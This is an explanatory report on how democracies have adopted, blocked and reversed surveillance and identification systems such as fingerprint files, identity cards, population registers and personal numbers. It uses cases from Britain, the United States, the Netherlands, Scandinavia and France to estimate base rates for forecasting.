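# How often and how fast democracies adopt surveillance and identification technologies

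## What counts as feasible, mandated, blocked and reversed

State surveillance and identification technologies are the tools governments use to establish who people are and record where they go, whom they contact and what they do. They include fingerprint files, identity cards, population registers, cameras that read number plates, DNA databases and facial recognition. Democracies have adopted many of these tools, rejected some, and abandoned a few after years of use. A forecaster can use this history to estimate roughly how likely a democracy is to use a working surveillance tool on its own population, and how soon.

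The question has become more pressing as AI makes it cheaper to recognise faces, search records and follow people through camera footage. Democracies adopt some workable systems and reject others. Britain put its civilian population on a register with compulsory identity cards in 1939, but in 2026 it dropped a plan for a digital identity ten months after announcing it. Counting how often each outcome occurs requires fixed definitions of feasible, mandated, blocked and reversed.

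### One identity card through every stage

A technology becomes feasible in the year someone first puts a working system into real operation anywhere in the world, not when it is invented or demonstrated in a laboratory. For a compulsory national identity card, that year is 1915 at the latest. Jon Agar's *Identity cards in Britain* describes how the wartime government compiled local registers of all adults that summer and issued cards to them, because ministers arguing about conscription wanted to know how many men were left.

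A system is mandated when a law or formal government order makes it compulsory for the public or authorises its use on the general population. Compulsion applies to identity cards, while authorisation covers cameras, since people don't have to do anything to be filmed. Parliament mandated Britain's second identity card in September 1939. A system is deployed once it is in routine operation across a country, or across the police forces or cities concerned. The 1939 card was clearly deployed, because the register held forty million entries and people had to show the card to renew a ration book. Whether the 1915 card was deployed is less clear. It was backed by law, but ministers lost interest once they had the figure they wanted, and people mislaid their cards or left them in drawers.

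The lag is the number of years between a technology becoming feasible and a given country deploying it. It can be zero in the first country to deploy the technology, if its first working system already covers the whole country. In other countries it can be decades.

Function creep is the spread of a system or its data beyond its approved uses. The 1939 act named national service, national security and rationing as its three purposes. Eleven years later, according to Agar, thirty-nine government agencies were using the records.

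A system is reversed when a country deploys it and then ends it or cuts it back substantially, as Britain did with its wartime identity card in 1952. Substitution means pursuing the same aim through a different and often less visible system. Before the wartime register closed, officials copied it to create the National Health Service's central register, and Agar, writing in the New Statesman, called the NHS document "a ghost of the ID card".

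A system is blocked when a government proposes it and a legislature, court, vote or government then stops it before routine operation. It is revived when it comes back in similar form after a block or a reversal. Parliament revived the old idea of an identity card when it authorised a new one in 2006. The next government repealed the law before the scheme reached general use, so that card was both mandated and blocked. In September 2025 ministers revived the idea again, as a digital card on people's phones to prove their right to work. Bangor University's *Mandatory digital ID cards abandoned* (2026) records that the government dropped the plan to make the card compulsory for that purpose the following January. In July, according to Reuters' *Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme* (2026), the incoming prime minister's spokesperson announced the end of the whole plan,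 which counts as a second block.

These terms describe outcomes, regardless of motive. An identity card counts as blocked whether a government drops it because of its cost or a court finds it unlawful. A high share of blocked systems would therefore not by itself show that democracies object to surveillance, since it might show that they are bad at large computer projects. *Managing digital identity* (2026), a review by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, gives some support to that second reading. It traces the weak take-up of GOV.UK Verify, an earlier scheme for proving identity online, to the government's failure to sort out how departments would handle identity from end to end.

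### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which an outcome occurred, and the cases judged comparable are the reference class. Suppose someone gives a party an 80 per cent chance of winning the next election because its opponents look weak. Tolchard (2022), in *A Guide to Making an Initial Forecast*, written for newcomers to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, would have that person first look up how often the party wins. If it has won 55 per cent of elections over its whole history and 30 per cent in the past decade, a figure nearer 50 per cent is a better starting point. The forecaster can then adjust that figure for what is special about this election.

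The classic illustration is a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, which Flyvbjerg (2006) repeats in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*. Kahneman belonged to a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. Everyone on the team privately estimated how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's expert how long similar teams had needed. The expert recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years, but had not thought of this when making an estimate a moment earlier. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

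Forecasters call estimating from the details of a case the inside view, and estimating from the record of similar cases the outside view. Flyvbjerg describes the outside view in three steps: choose a class of past cases, establish how their outcomes were distributed, and place the new case in that distribution. Evidence from a large forecasting tournament suggests that this helps. Participants noted which parts of their training they had used for each prediction, and AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the use of "comparison classes" was correlated with greater accuracy. The correlation may arise because careful forecasters are more likely both to use comparison classes and to be accurate.

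A base rate is a weaker guide to political decisions than to hair colour. *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate*, Beck's essay for the forecasting site Metaculus, gives an example of each. If 5 per cent of a population has red hair, a person drawn at random has a 5 per cent chance of having it. If North Korea had tested a long-range missile in 5 per cent of past years, 5 per cent would be a sensible first guess for next year, but there would be no fixed probability, because a government decides whether to test. The same limit applies to base rates for surveillance systems, which governments also choose whether to adopt.

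A proposal for live facial recognition in Britain belongs to several classes, including surveillance systems in democracies, police technologies, biometric systems and British proposals of every kind, and each class may give a different rate. Beck quotes the logician John Venn, who saw in the nineteenth century that a narrower class resembles the case at hand more closely but contains fewer examples. One remedy is to compute the rate for several classes and compare the results.

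Even a well-chosen reference class misleads when conditions change. American inflation had exceeded 5 per cent in 15 of 73 years but in none of the last 30, so the base rate depended on the period chosen. Beck relied too heavily on such figures and failed to foresee the surge after the pandemic. Flyvbjerg concedes a similar problem with unfamiliar technologies, because precedents are hard to find. That objection applies to AI-enabled surveillance, though much of it does old jobs, such as checking identity or watching a street, by new means, and those jobs have precedents.

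### The rules of the count

A case is one proposal by one government for one system. A proposal from a campaign group or think tank becomes a case only if a government takes it up. Revising a plan does not create a new case, so the British digital identity plan of 2025–26 counts as a single blocked case, although ministers retreated twice. A plan that returns after being blocked or reversed counts as a new case and is also classed as a revival.

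Counting each formal government plan as a separate case keeps repeated attempts visible, but it gives more weight to governments that persist. *The absurdity card*, a column on the netwars site about the 2025 plan, puts the usual interval between British identity card proposals since the war at about five years. If every one had been a formal government plan, Britain alone would supply some fourteen cases since 1952, nearly all of them blocked and hardly independent of one another. Counting by country would avoid this, but it would reduce seven decades of attempts to a single refusal.

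A country counts as a democracy in a given year if V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, classed it as an electoral or liberal democracy that year. V-Dem sorts countries into four types, largely from experts' ratings. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* defines closed autocracies as countries without multiparty elections for the executive. Electoral autocracies hold such elections, but without enough freedom of expression and association, or without enough fairness. Electoral democracies hold free and fair multiparty elections, and liberal democracies also have equality before the law, civil liberties, and courts and a legislature that constrain the executive. The United States dropped from liberal to electoral democracy in 2025, so it still counts as a democracy. India and Singapore, which often come up in arguments about digital identity, were electoral autocracies in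 2025. Decisions in such countries count only for years in which V-Dem rated them democratic.

Any such line separates some similar countries. Our World in Data's *The “Regimes of the World” data*, a guide to the classification, gives the example of Zambia, which at one point appeared as an autocracy for 1994–2004 with a score of 0.49 and as a democracy from 2005, when it barely crossed the threshold of 0.5. V-Dem's best estimate for 2025 is 87 democracies, but measurement error means the number could be anywhere from 74 to 95. This uncertainty hardly matters for the long-established democracies that supply most of the well-documented cases, but it can decide whether a case from a newer democracy counts.

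A system that a state adopts without a specific law counts as deployed but not mandated. For example, a police force may buy cameras under its general powers and use them for years before any legislature votes on them. Counting only mandated systems would miss such adoptions, and treating all deployed systems as mandated would wrongly imply that a legislature had approved them.

### What the record leaves out

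A count of adoptions and defeats drawn from memory or newspapers will contain too many defeats and too few adoptions, making democracies look more resistant than they are. This is because public fights produce petitions, votes and headlines, while most purchases are recorded only in invoices. Liberty, a civil liberties group that opposed Britain's digital ID scheme, reports in its "obituary" for the scheme, *Digital ID* (2026), that three million people signed a petition against it. It adds that migrants must still use the eVisa, a digital proof of status, and that government identity projects older than the scheme continue with less scrutiny. The National Audit Office counts 275 private firms in Britain that provide services such as right-to-work, right-to-rent and disclosure checks, and few people could name one.

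Ideas that no government proposed distort the count in the opposite direction. If an official considers a system and decides that the public would never accept it, there is no proposal to count. A list of proposals gives the probability that a technology is adopted once a government proposes it. The probability that it is adopted once it works must be lower wherever adoption begins with a proposal, because some governments never propose it. Measuring this second probability directly would mean checking every feasible technology against every democracy. Ten technologies and 87 countries already make 870 pairs, and many of those pairs probably have no written history.

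The third distortion comes from cases that are still unfinished. European Union member states must offer their citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. As of early December, nobody knows how many will meet the deadline, how many people will use the wallets, or whether some government will later cut them back, so calling the wallets a success or a failure would be a guess. A case that looks settled can also change. A count made in 1949 would have recorded the British wartime identity card as deployed, but the government abolished the card three years later.

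The lags recorded so far for recent technologies also understate the eventual average, because slow adopters have not adopted yet. If a tool became feasible in 2016, every adoption on record by 2026 has a lag of ten years or less. Comparing facial recognition with fingerprints without allowing for this could make adoption seem to have sped up when it hasn't.

### Earlier collections of restraint

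Two research projects have collected cases in which people could have used a technology but held back. Both were motivated by questions about AI, and neither was designed to study surveillance.

AI Impacts, a group that researches the likely course of AI, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases in which an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because it would harm others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then pick a promising one to investigate. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three completed investigations: geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Its longer list of candidates not yet investigated includes airships and fracking but no surveillance systems.

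The three studies contain ideas worth testing on surveillance. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued* notes that regulators are blamed if something they approved goes wrong and get little credit if it goes well, which helps explain how they can hold back technologies worth billions. For surveillance the incentive is probably the reverse, since a minister who refuses the police a tool risks blame for the next attack. The essay's main caveat about its own cases is that it is unclear who would have profited, and so how tempted anyone was. This is easier to determine for surveillance, because the state both pays for the system and uses it.

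The second project is *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas. It groups delays by cause, such as bureaucratic infighting or uncertainty about the law (English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them). It also lists technologies that states considered and abandoned, among them radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or contemplated. Most of the entries are weapons or other military projects. The closest to a state information system is OGAS, a Soviet forerunner of the internet that a committee cancelled. Maas has put the full longlist at about 160 candidates, many of which still need analysis. He called the work an initial primer in *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, a version of the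 essay for an online forum.

Maas argues that the list is, if anything, too short, because people remember dangerous new weapons and largely forget the ones that were never built. That is plausible for weapons, but with identity cards people seem to remember the abandoned schemes better than the copied health register.

Neither collection can yield a rate, regardless of its quality, because both select cases in which restraint occurred. A hundred and sixty instances of restraint could be most of the relevant decisions or a tiny fraction of them, and the lists do not include adoptions, as the Carnegie Endowment's index of AI surveillance does. Maas and AI Impacts wanted to know whether restraint is possible and what causes it, and a handful of well-understood cases is enough for that. To estimate odds, a forecaster also needs the cases in which a government had the same choice and adopted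 the technology.

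## Fingerprints, registers and wartime identity cards, 1890–1952

Police in London, Paris and New York were keeping suspects' fingerprints within about fifteen years of the first working file. Governments that wanted to register everyone, by fingerprint or by card, had much less success in peacetime. War made legislatures more willing to accept universal registration, and several European countries kept identity cards that a dictatorship had introduced.

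### Filing suspects by their fingers

Police can't find a prisoner's record in a file arranged by name if he gives a false one. Fingerprints could solve this problem, but they first had to be classified, because a clerk can't compare each new set with every card on file. Juan Vucetich, a police official in the Argentine province of Buenos Aires, had a classification system running in 1891. Edward Henry, head of the Bengal police, and his assistants Azizul Haque and Hem Chandra Bose devised another a few years later.

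Henry's system starts from whorls, the patterns in which the ridges circle a centre. Each of the ten fingers either has a whorl or does not, which gives 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations. The clerk numbers the fingers from 1 (right thumb) to 10 (left little finger). A whorl scores 16 on finger 1 or 2, 8 on finger 3 or 4, 4 on finger 5 or 6, 2 on finger 7 or 8, and 1 on finger 9 or 10. The clerk totals the even-numbered and odd-numbered fingers separately, adds one to each total, and writes the even total over the odd. A prisoner with whorls only on the thumbs (fingers 1 and 6) is classified as 5 over 17. If the police have fingerprinted that person before, under any name, the earlier card is in the 5/17 group.

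Some groups of fingerprint cards filled much faster than others because many people have no whorls. Clerks therefore narrowed the search by the direction and ridge count of the loops, then compared the last few cards by eye. The method needed prints from all ten fingers, so it could identify a person in custody but was little help with a single smudged print at a crime scene.

Scotland Yard opened its fingerprint bureau in 1901, and New York's police were classifying prints by 1906. Time's *Clean Finger Prints*, from the early 1930s, put the US federal collection at 3,540,784 records. The collection was growing by about 2,200 prints a day and could answer 45 per cent of queries. In 1932 J. Edgar Hoover, who directed the bureau that became the FBI, announced a wider exchange of prints with foreign police. His *International Exchange of Fingerprints* names Argentina, Belgium and Brazil among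 the participating countries.

Police fingerprint files became feasible in 1891, were in use in London by 1901 and New York by 1906, and have been used ever since. Kayser-Bril (2025) points out in *Remote biometric identification is a colonial boomerang* that European detectives limited the new files to criminals and suspects. The American files already included federal employees, and many American companies took job applicants' fingerprints.

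### Fingerprints for everyone

Officials fingerprinted ordinary people before the police kept fingerprint files. In the 1860s William Herschel, a British administrator in Bengal, began having Indians put their prints on contracts, deeds and pension claims. Kayser-Bril calls this the first attempt to submit an entire population to biometric identification, though it reached only people who had papers to sign, and the colonial government did not depend on their votes.

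Vucetich wanted a file on everyone in Buenos Aires, and in 1916 the province passed a law creating a general register under his direction, with fingerprints from all residents. Residents objected that it treated them as criminals, and the authorities cancelled it. The register had been feasible with the methods of 1891 but never reached routine operation, so this report counts it as blocked in 1917.

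In the United States, new alarms prompted proposals for universal fingerprinting. In December 1917, eight months after the country entered the First World War, a New York official named Archibald Stevenson called for every man and woman to carry a card with a signature, photograph and fingerprints. He argued that officers had no sure way to tell an enemy alien from anyone else, according to The Evening Call's *Fingerprint Each Person in America, Stevenson Demands* (1917). In 1933 Senator Royal Copeland wanted universal fingerprinting to fight racketeering. The theologian J. Gresham Machen replied, in *Against Fingerprinting*, that people would now accept almost anything that someone solemnly declared to be "necessary". Hoover then ran a national fingerprinting campaign, with John D. Rockefeller Jr. among its supporters. It was to begin with the compulsory fingerprinting of public employees,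 but Today in Civil Liberties History's *Fingerprint Everyone! FBI Begins National Program* records that the campaign soon lost momentum.

Public hostility does not explain the failure. In January 1937 Gallup polled 3,019 adults face to face, and 68 per cent approved of requiring everyone in the country to be fingerprinted. YouGov's *Should all Americans be fingerprinted* (2022) repeated the question and found 42 per cent in favour. Krajewska, in a history of American identity card proposals from 1915 to 2016, also treats the idea that Americans simply oppose such cards as a myth.

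Congress did require noncitizens to register and be fingerprinted. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *House Reverses Itself* reported that, about a decade before the Second World War, the House of Representatives added alien registration to a census bill and dropped it two days later. After a spy trial in December 1938, Gallup's *Fingerprinting U.S. Noncitizens* found 79 per cent in favour of registering and fingerprinting noncitizens. Congress enacted both requirements in June 1940, with Europe at war (U.S. Congress, 1940). Support for fingerprinting noncitizens was only eleven points higher than support for fingerprinting everyone. A bigger difference was that noncitizens could not vote. The law article *Proving Identity* finds the same pattern in earlier American duties to carry papers, which fell on free Black people, Chinese immigrants and vagrants.

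Universal fingerprinting in the United States was first proposed in 1917, and a federal bureau promoted it in the 1930s. It was never mandated and counts as blocked. Fingerprinting of noncitizens, however, was mandated and in operation in 1940.

### The Social Security number

Americans nevertheless acquired something close to a universal identifier. In 1936 the board that ran the new federal pension scheme began giving each worker a number to credit contributions to the right account. Alf Landon, the Republican who lost that year's presidential election in a landslide, had warned that the scheme would open the way to "federal snooping", perhaps even fingerprinting.

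The Social Security number spread because it was convenient. In 1943 President Roosevelt ordered federal agencies to use it when they set up new numbered files on individuals. The tax authorities adopted it in the early 1960s, and the armed forces later used it in place of their own serial numbers. For a quarter of a century the card carried a notice that it was not for identification. During the debate on the Privacy Act of 1974, Senator Barry Goldwater warned of what would follow once the number became a universal identifier, in a speech quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

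The Social Security number was in use and required for pension contributions in 1936. By the 1970s it was used as a general identifier, though no law had established it as one. Roosevelt's order comes closest to a decision to create a general identifier, but it dealt with federal record-keeping and Congress did not vote on it.

### Britain's two identity cards

Britain twice issued a card to its whole adult population. On 15 August 1915 everyone between 15 and 65 had to register, each on a separate form, and officials distributed about 29 million forms, according to Hoby & District History's *National Registration Act 1915*. The register gave ministers the figure they wanted, 1,413,900 men still available in England and Wales, and then had no further use. In July 1919 came the news that nobody need keep it up to date, which the Manchester Guardian compared to "reading the funeral service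 over a mummy", according to Agar.

The first British identity card was feasible, mandated and issued in 1915, fell out of use by 1919, and lost its legal basis on 31 August 1921. People forgot it so thoroughly that in 1951 the Marquess of Reading told the House of Lords that the First World War's registration law had involved no identity cards (Hansard, 1951).

Sylvanus Vivian, the Registrar-General who designed the second card, had studied the failure of the first. He concluded in 1934 that a card people had no reason to keep would need "parasitic vitality", borrowed from an institution they could not do without. Food rationing served that purpose. Parliament passed the National Registration Bill in two days, on 4 and 5 September 1939. Under the UK Parliament's *National Registration Act, 1939* (1939), the register held seven particulars, including age, occupation, address and marital status.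 A constable in uniform could demand the card, and refusal carried up to a month in prison or a £5 fine.

The card showed a name and address but no date of birth. An official who doubted the bearer could ask for the date and check it against the register, and Vivian rejected adding a photograph because the plain card made this test possible. But forgers copied the official stamp by drawing circles round a penny and a sixpence in indelible pencil, and a friend of Reading's who had lost a card got a new one by giving a name and address without proving either.

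Agar's figures of three and 39 count official purposes and agencies respectively, though writers on function creep often cite them as a rise from three uses to 39. The act's text lists no purposes. A fairer comparison uses the government's 1951 defence of the card, which named national service, security, food rationing, the National Health Service, family allowances and post-war credits (repayments of wartime tax). That makes six purposes, up from three, and the true number was higher because the last two were only examples of "other services". Official purposes therefore at least doubled. The number of agencies probably grew too, but nobody has published a figure for 1939 to compare with the 39.

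Traffic policing was not among the six. In 1950 Constable Muckle stopped Clarence Willcock, a Liberal, for speeding in north London and asked for his identity card, as standing orders required officers to do with everyone they stopped. Willcock refused, arguing that the emergency behind the act was over. The magistrates convicted him but did not punish him. On appeal in June 1951, seven judges held that the act remained in force because it would end only when the government issued an order declaring the emergency over. The case summary *Clarence Henry Willcock v Muckle* records that Lord Goddard, the Lord Chief Justice, approved of the magistrates' leniency and said that although the police had the power to demand the card, doing so routinely was "wholly unreasonable".

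Willcock had lost, but the police changed their practice. A week later a minister told the Commons that London officers would demand cards only when absolutely necessary, for example from people suspected of serious crime or desertion (Hansard, 1951). Willcock destroyed a card for press photographers outside the National Liberal Club, and the Lords passed Reading's motion calling the cards "unnecessary and oppressive", according to the Liberal Democrat History Group's *Harry Willcock* (2014). The Labour government still kept the cards.

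In October 1951 the Conservatives won a general election. On 21 February 1952 the new Minister of Health, Harry Crookshank, announced that people no longer had to hold or show a card, and estimated that this would save about 1,500 staff and £500,000 (Hansard, 1952). Money was a real argument for abolition, since civil servants who reviewed the register after Willcock's challenge had found that it cost £800,000 a year and saved between £522,000 and £722,000. They had still recommended keeping it, mainly because rebuilding it in another war would cost £1 million. Food rationing, which had sustained the card, lasted until 1954. Agar gives the judges' criticism much of the credit for abolition, but the judges had upheld the law, and abolition came only after a change of government.

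Crookshank also said that patients would keep their registration numbers for the health service and that departments could get much of the same information from National Insurance records. The second British card was feasible from 1915, made compulsory and brought into use in September 1939, and withdrawn in February 1952, with the health register as its substitute.

### Registers turned on minorities

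The civil servants who reviewed the British register also considered how a communist or fascist government could use it. They thought it would be useful for finding a particular person, but such a government could not use it to identify Jews or Catholic priests, because it did not record religion.

Before the war, the Netherlands built a population register meant to follow each person "from cradle to grave", as its director put it in 1938. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) describes how J. L. Lentz, who headed the registration office under the German occupation, had by early 1941 adapted it into special registers of Jews and Gypsies. These registers and the linked identity cards helped the occupiers find people for deportation. About 73 per cent of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40 per cent of Jews in Belgium and 25 per cent in France.

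Such a gap between countries could have other causes, including the form of German rule and the chances of escape. Seltzer and Anderson's second comparison is more telling. Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere who were living in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and the best explanation they can find is that refugees more often avoided registration. Refugees had also seen Nazi persecution before and may have gone into hiding sooner, so the register's share of the difference remains uncertain. However, a senior German official in the occupation government stressed the register's importance in September 1941. The register was in operation by 1938, and the occupiers used it against Jews and Gypsies from 1941. Soon after 1945 the Dutch removed religion from the register but kept the rest in use.

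The United States had no population register, but the Census Bureau helped the army locate Japanese Americans. Two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the bureau issued the first of a series of tables on people of Japanese ancestry. It went on to give the army maps with the number of Japanese Americans on each city block, which showed soldiers which streets to search but did not name individuals. It also sent a senior statistician to San Francisco to help with their removal. In early 1942 the bureau's director backed a plan for a national population register, but the plan failed.

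Whether the bureau also handed over names was disputed for decades. Section 1402 of the Second War Powers Act, passed in March 1942, had made it legal, and Los Angeles Times (2007) reported evidence that the bureau had lobbied for the law. The bureau had no record of any such release and denied making one, so Anderson and Seltzer searched the files of its parent department. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* reported that they found an August 1943 request from the Treasury Secretary for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, which the bureau had supplied within seven days. The New York Sun's *Census Bureau Aided Internment Of Japanese, Researchers Say* reported that the list was found in Roosevelt's presidential library. Seltzer suspected from the speed that such requests were routine, but the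 documents prove only this one release, and nobody knows whether the Secret Service watched anyone on the list.

Officials had already used census answers to prosecute men who had not registered for the draft in the First World War. President Taft's proclamation for the 1910 census had promised that it had nothing to do with army service, but officials argued that the proclamation was not law (Anderson and Seltzer 2009, *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*). The census long predated both wars. Congress mandated wider use of its answers in 1942, and that power ended in 1947.

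### How emergency powers ended, and which cards survived

The wording of a wartime law affected how long it lasted. The British act of 1915 was to run for the length of the war "and no longer", and section 1402 in the United States also ended after the war. The act of 1939 needed a government order to end it. Ministers who found the register useful did not issue one, and the card outlasted the war in Europe by nearly seven years. Reading pointed out that in October 1950 ministers had ended another emergency law with an identical clause. Reading also asked whether any government would have proposed identity cards to Parliament in 1946 if the law had not already existed. Britain's next identity card law did not come into force until 2006.

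Some democracies inherited identity cards from dictatorships and occupiers. In Germany, the Nazi government created an identity card in 1938 and required Jews, among others, to hold one. West Germany's parliament passed a law in 1950 requiring everyone over 16 to have identity papers. Franco's government decreed a Spanish card in 1944 and began issuing it widely, with fingerprints, in 1951. The democracy that followed kept it compulsory. In France, the wartime Vichy regime made a card compulsory in 1940. The French republic kept a national card but made it voluntary in 1955.

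The Netherlands, by contrast, dropped its compulsory identity card after the war. The Dutch government had rejected Lentz's proposal for one shortly before the German invasion, on the ground that it treated every citizen as a potential criminal, and the occupiers imposed the card in 1941. The Dutch may have dropped it because voters had known it only as an instrument of occupation and their own government had already refused it, whereas German and Spanish officials had built years of routine around theirs. This explanation fits four countries, which is too few to test it. The Netherlands brought back a general duty to show identification in 2005.

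These cards do not count as democratic adoptions because no democracy chose to introduce them. The later decisions to keep or drop them were democratic, but a government faces very different odds when it proposes a new card than when it keeps one that people already carry. Germany mandated its card in 1938 and re-enacted it in 1950. Spain mandated its card in 1944 and kept it after 1977, while France mandated one in 1940 and made it voluntary in 1955. The Netherlands blocked a card in 1940, had one imposed under occupation in 1941, reversed the mandate after 1945 and revived it in 2005.

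## Personal numbers, central databanks and the linked census, 1947–2026

A government that gives every resident a permanent number can match each person's tax, health and housing files without requiring anyone to carry a card. Sweden and Denmark numbered their whole populations with little resistance. Between 1965 and 1983, opponents in the United States, France, the Netherlands and West Germany stopped plans for central databanks, common numbers or a census tied to population registers. The Dutch and German governments later linked their files in other ways, and in 2025 the United States began using its Social Security records to check voters' citizenship.

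### How officials join two files

Record linkage means finding the entries that describe the same person in separate files. A shared personal number makes this easy. If the tax office and the housing register both hold each resident's number, a computer can sort the two files by number and join the entries that match. The main danger is a typing error that turns one person's number into another's, and many countries add a check digit to catch such errors.

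A Swedish personal number consists of a six-digit birth date, a three-digit serial number and, since 1967, a check digit. For a man born on 18 December 1981 with the serial number 987, the computer multiplies the digits 811218987 alternately by 2 and 1, which gives 16, 1, 2, 2, 2, 8, 18, 8 and 14. The digits of those products add up to 44, so the check digit is 6, which brings the total to the next multiple of ten. If someone mistypes a single digit, the total is no longer a multiple of ten and the computer rejects the entry.

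Where files share no personal number, officials compare names, birth dates and addresses. Comparing every entry in two files of a million people each would take a trillion comparisons, so the computer compares only entries that agree on something reliable, such as the date of birth. Eighty years contain about 29,000 birth dates, which leaves each entry with about 34 candidates instead of a million.

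The computer then scores each candidate by a method that Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter of Canada's statistics office formalised in 1969. For each detail, it divides the chance of the observed result if the entries describe the same person by the chance if they describe different people. Surnames might agree for 95 per cent of true pairs and 0.1 per cent of strangers, so agreement gives a ratio of 950. Agreement on sex gives a ratio of about 2. If the postcodes differ, as they might for 20 per cent of true pairs and nearly all strangers, the ratio is 0.2. Multiplying the three ratios gives 380. With 34 candidates, the odds that this one is the right person are then about eleven to one, assuming that the person is in the second file.

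Officials accept links that score above one threshold, reject those below another and send the rest to a clerk. An error rate of one link in twelve may do little harm to a national average, but it matters a great deal when a link decides whether someone gets a benefit or can vote.

Statisticians can produce a census without a questionnaire by making a series of such links. They start from the population register, which gives each resident's age, sex and address. They match the addresses to a register of dwellings and treat people in the same dwelling as a household. Employers' tax returns supply jobs and incomes, and school and university records supply qualifications. They then publish totals without names. The totals omit anything no agency records, such as religion in most countries, and still include people who have moved abroad without reporting it.

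### Sweden and Denmark

Sweden already had most of what it needed to number its residents, because parish clergy had kept lists of them since the seventeenth century. In 1947 the state mandated a personal number and gave one to each person on the existing registers, so a number for every resident was feasible by then at the latest. Tax offices, hospitals and banks later adopted it. A dispute over the 1970 census led parliament to pass the first national data protection law in 1973, but the law regulated computer files and made no change to the number, which remains in use.

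Denmark's municipalities had kept population registers since 1924. In 1968 the state combined them in one central computer register and gave every resident a ten-digit number, partly so that it could begin deducting income tax from wages in 1970. By the end of the 1970s it also had a national register of buildings and dwellings, and in 1981 Danish statisticians compiled the first census drawn entirely from registers. Denmark both mandated and deployed its number in 1968, a lag of 21 years from 1947. Its register-based census became feasible and was in operation in the same year, 1981, a lag of zero.

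Few people objected when Sweden numbered its population in 1947 or when Denmark opened its register, likely because both countries were improving registers that people already had to join and so made no new demand of them. Sweden also acted before governments had computers, which may explain the lack of objection there. That can't explain the Danish case, because Denmark opened its register in the same year that American opponents defeated a plan that involved no new number.

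### The National Data Center and SAFARI

In 1965 American social scientists recommended that the federal government store its statistical agencies' data in one centre and open it to researchers. *Statistical Dèjá Vu* (Kraus 2013) traces the idea to cheaper computing and to the new social programmes of the 1960s, which created a demand for evidence. The Bureau of the Budget, the president's budget office, took up the plan, so it counts as a government proposal.

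Supporters wanted the centre to produce averages rather than files on individuals. But to measure how training affected later earnings, for example, it would have had to use names or Social Security numbers to join each person's records from different agencies. Safeguards could have limited who saw the joined records, but the centre would still have had to create them.

Cornelius Gallagher, a congressman from New Jersey, held hearings in 1966 on the National Data Center, which had been proposed the year before. Time reported that he and others saw it as a "computerized fact vampire" that would take data from some 20 agencies, including the tax authorities. *The Federal Data Center* (Chartrand, 1968), a survey for Congress, covers those hearings and the report of a task force under the economist Carl Kaysen, which still favoured a centre. According to History News Network, public outcry ended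 the plan. Opponents had blocked it by 1968, and it was never mandated. In 1968, Denmark's register made a central computer file on a whole population feasible.

The Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from disclosing a person's records without consent, with exceptions that include any "routine use" an agency has announced. In 1977 the federal welfare department compared welfare rolls with the government payroll by computer to look for fraud. Congress regulated such matching in 1988 but did not ban it. Agencies could therefore join files two at a time, which replaced at least part of what a central databank would have done.

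France had a better starting point for a linked system. Its statistics institute, INSEE, had inherited from the Vichy period a register of people born in France and the 13-digit number still used for social security. In the early 1970s INSEE began a project, known by the acronym SAFARI, to computerise the register and have government files share the number. On 21 March 1974 Le Monde exposed the project under a headline about a hunt for the French, and described the interior ministry's hopes of merging police files on a powerful new computer.

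Within days the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, forbade ministries to connect their files without his approval. A commission was then set up, and the data protection law of January 1978 followed, creating a supervisory authority, the CNIL. The law also required a decree, issued after the CNIL had given its opinion, before anyone could use the national register to process personal data. At the end of 1998, parliament let the tax authorities use the personal number. Judging by the Danish example, SAFARI was feasible from 1968. It was proposed in the early 1970s, blocked in 1974 and partly revived by the 1998 tax link.

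### The Dutch refusers

For its 1971 census, the Dutch statistics office, CBS, planned to use a computer for the first time and to put names on the forms so that it could check the answers against the population registers. CBS's own history, *Census forms burned in the street*, describes how a government committee was at the same time planning a central register that would assign everyone a number. A Committee for Census Vigilance objected that the registers already held enough for a sample survey, that questions on belief, disability and income were too personal, and that named forms could be traced to individuals. A journalist recalled how useful a good population register had been to the German occupiers. In January 1971, 25 organisations called for a boycott. Protesters burned forms, and a youth group sold yellow stars bearing the national emergency number.

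Dutch ministers promised to delete details about vulnerable groups after six months, and not to prosecute the children of Jews or Resistance fighters for refusing. The census office failed to obtain forms from almost 300,000 people, or 2.3 per cent of the population, but most of them had been out on census day. Just over 23,000 people, or 0.2 per cent, refused. *Only Sheep Let Themselves Be Counted* (Frohman 2012), a history of the German census protests, puts the Dutch refusal rate at 30 per cent. The office's figure is more credible, since its staff had to fill in the missing people from municipal records and so knew how many there were.

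The protest had more effect on the next census. In pilot surveys for 1981, 26 per cent of people did not respond. The government never held the count, and the non-response brought the Dutch census to an end. According to CBS, only 7 per cent of those who didn't respond gave privacy or fear of misuse as the reason, and by far the most common answer was a lack of interest in surveys. Open objectors were therefore fewer than one in fifty of the people surveyed, though some who mistrusted the government may have found it easier to say they weren't interested.

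Dutch researchers complained that the statistics office had given in needlessly. The office had little desire for another census after the uproar of the 1970s, and the pilot results gave it a reason to stop. Tired officials and bored respondents did at least as much as privacy campaigners to end the census, so a forecaster who coded 1981 as a victory for the campaigners would give them too much credit.

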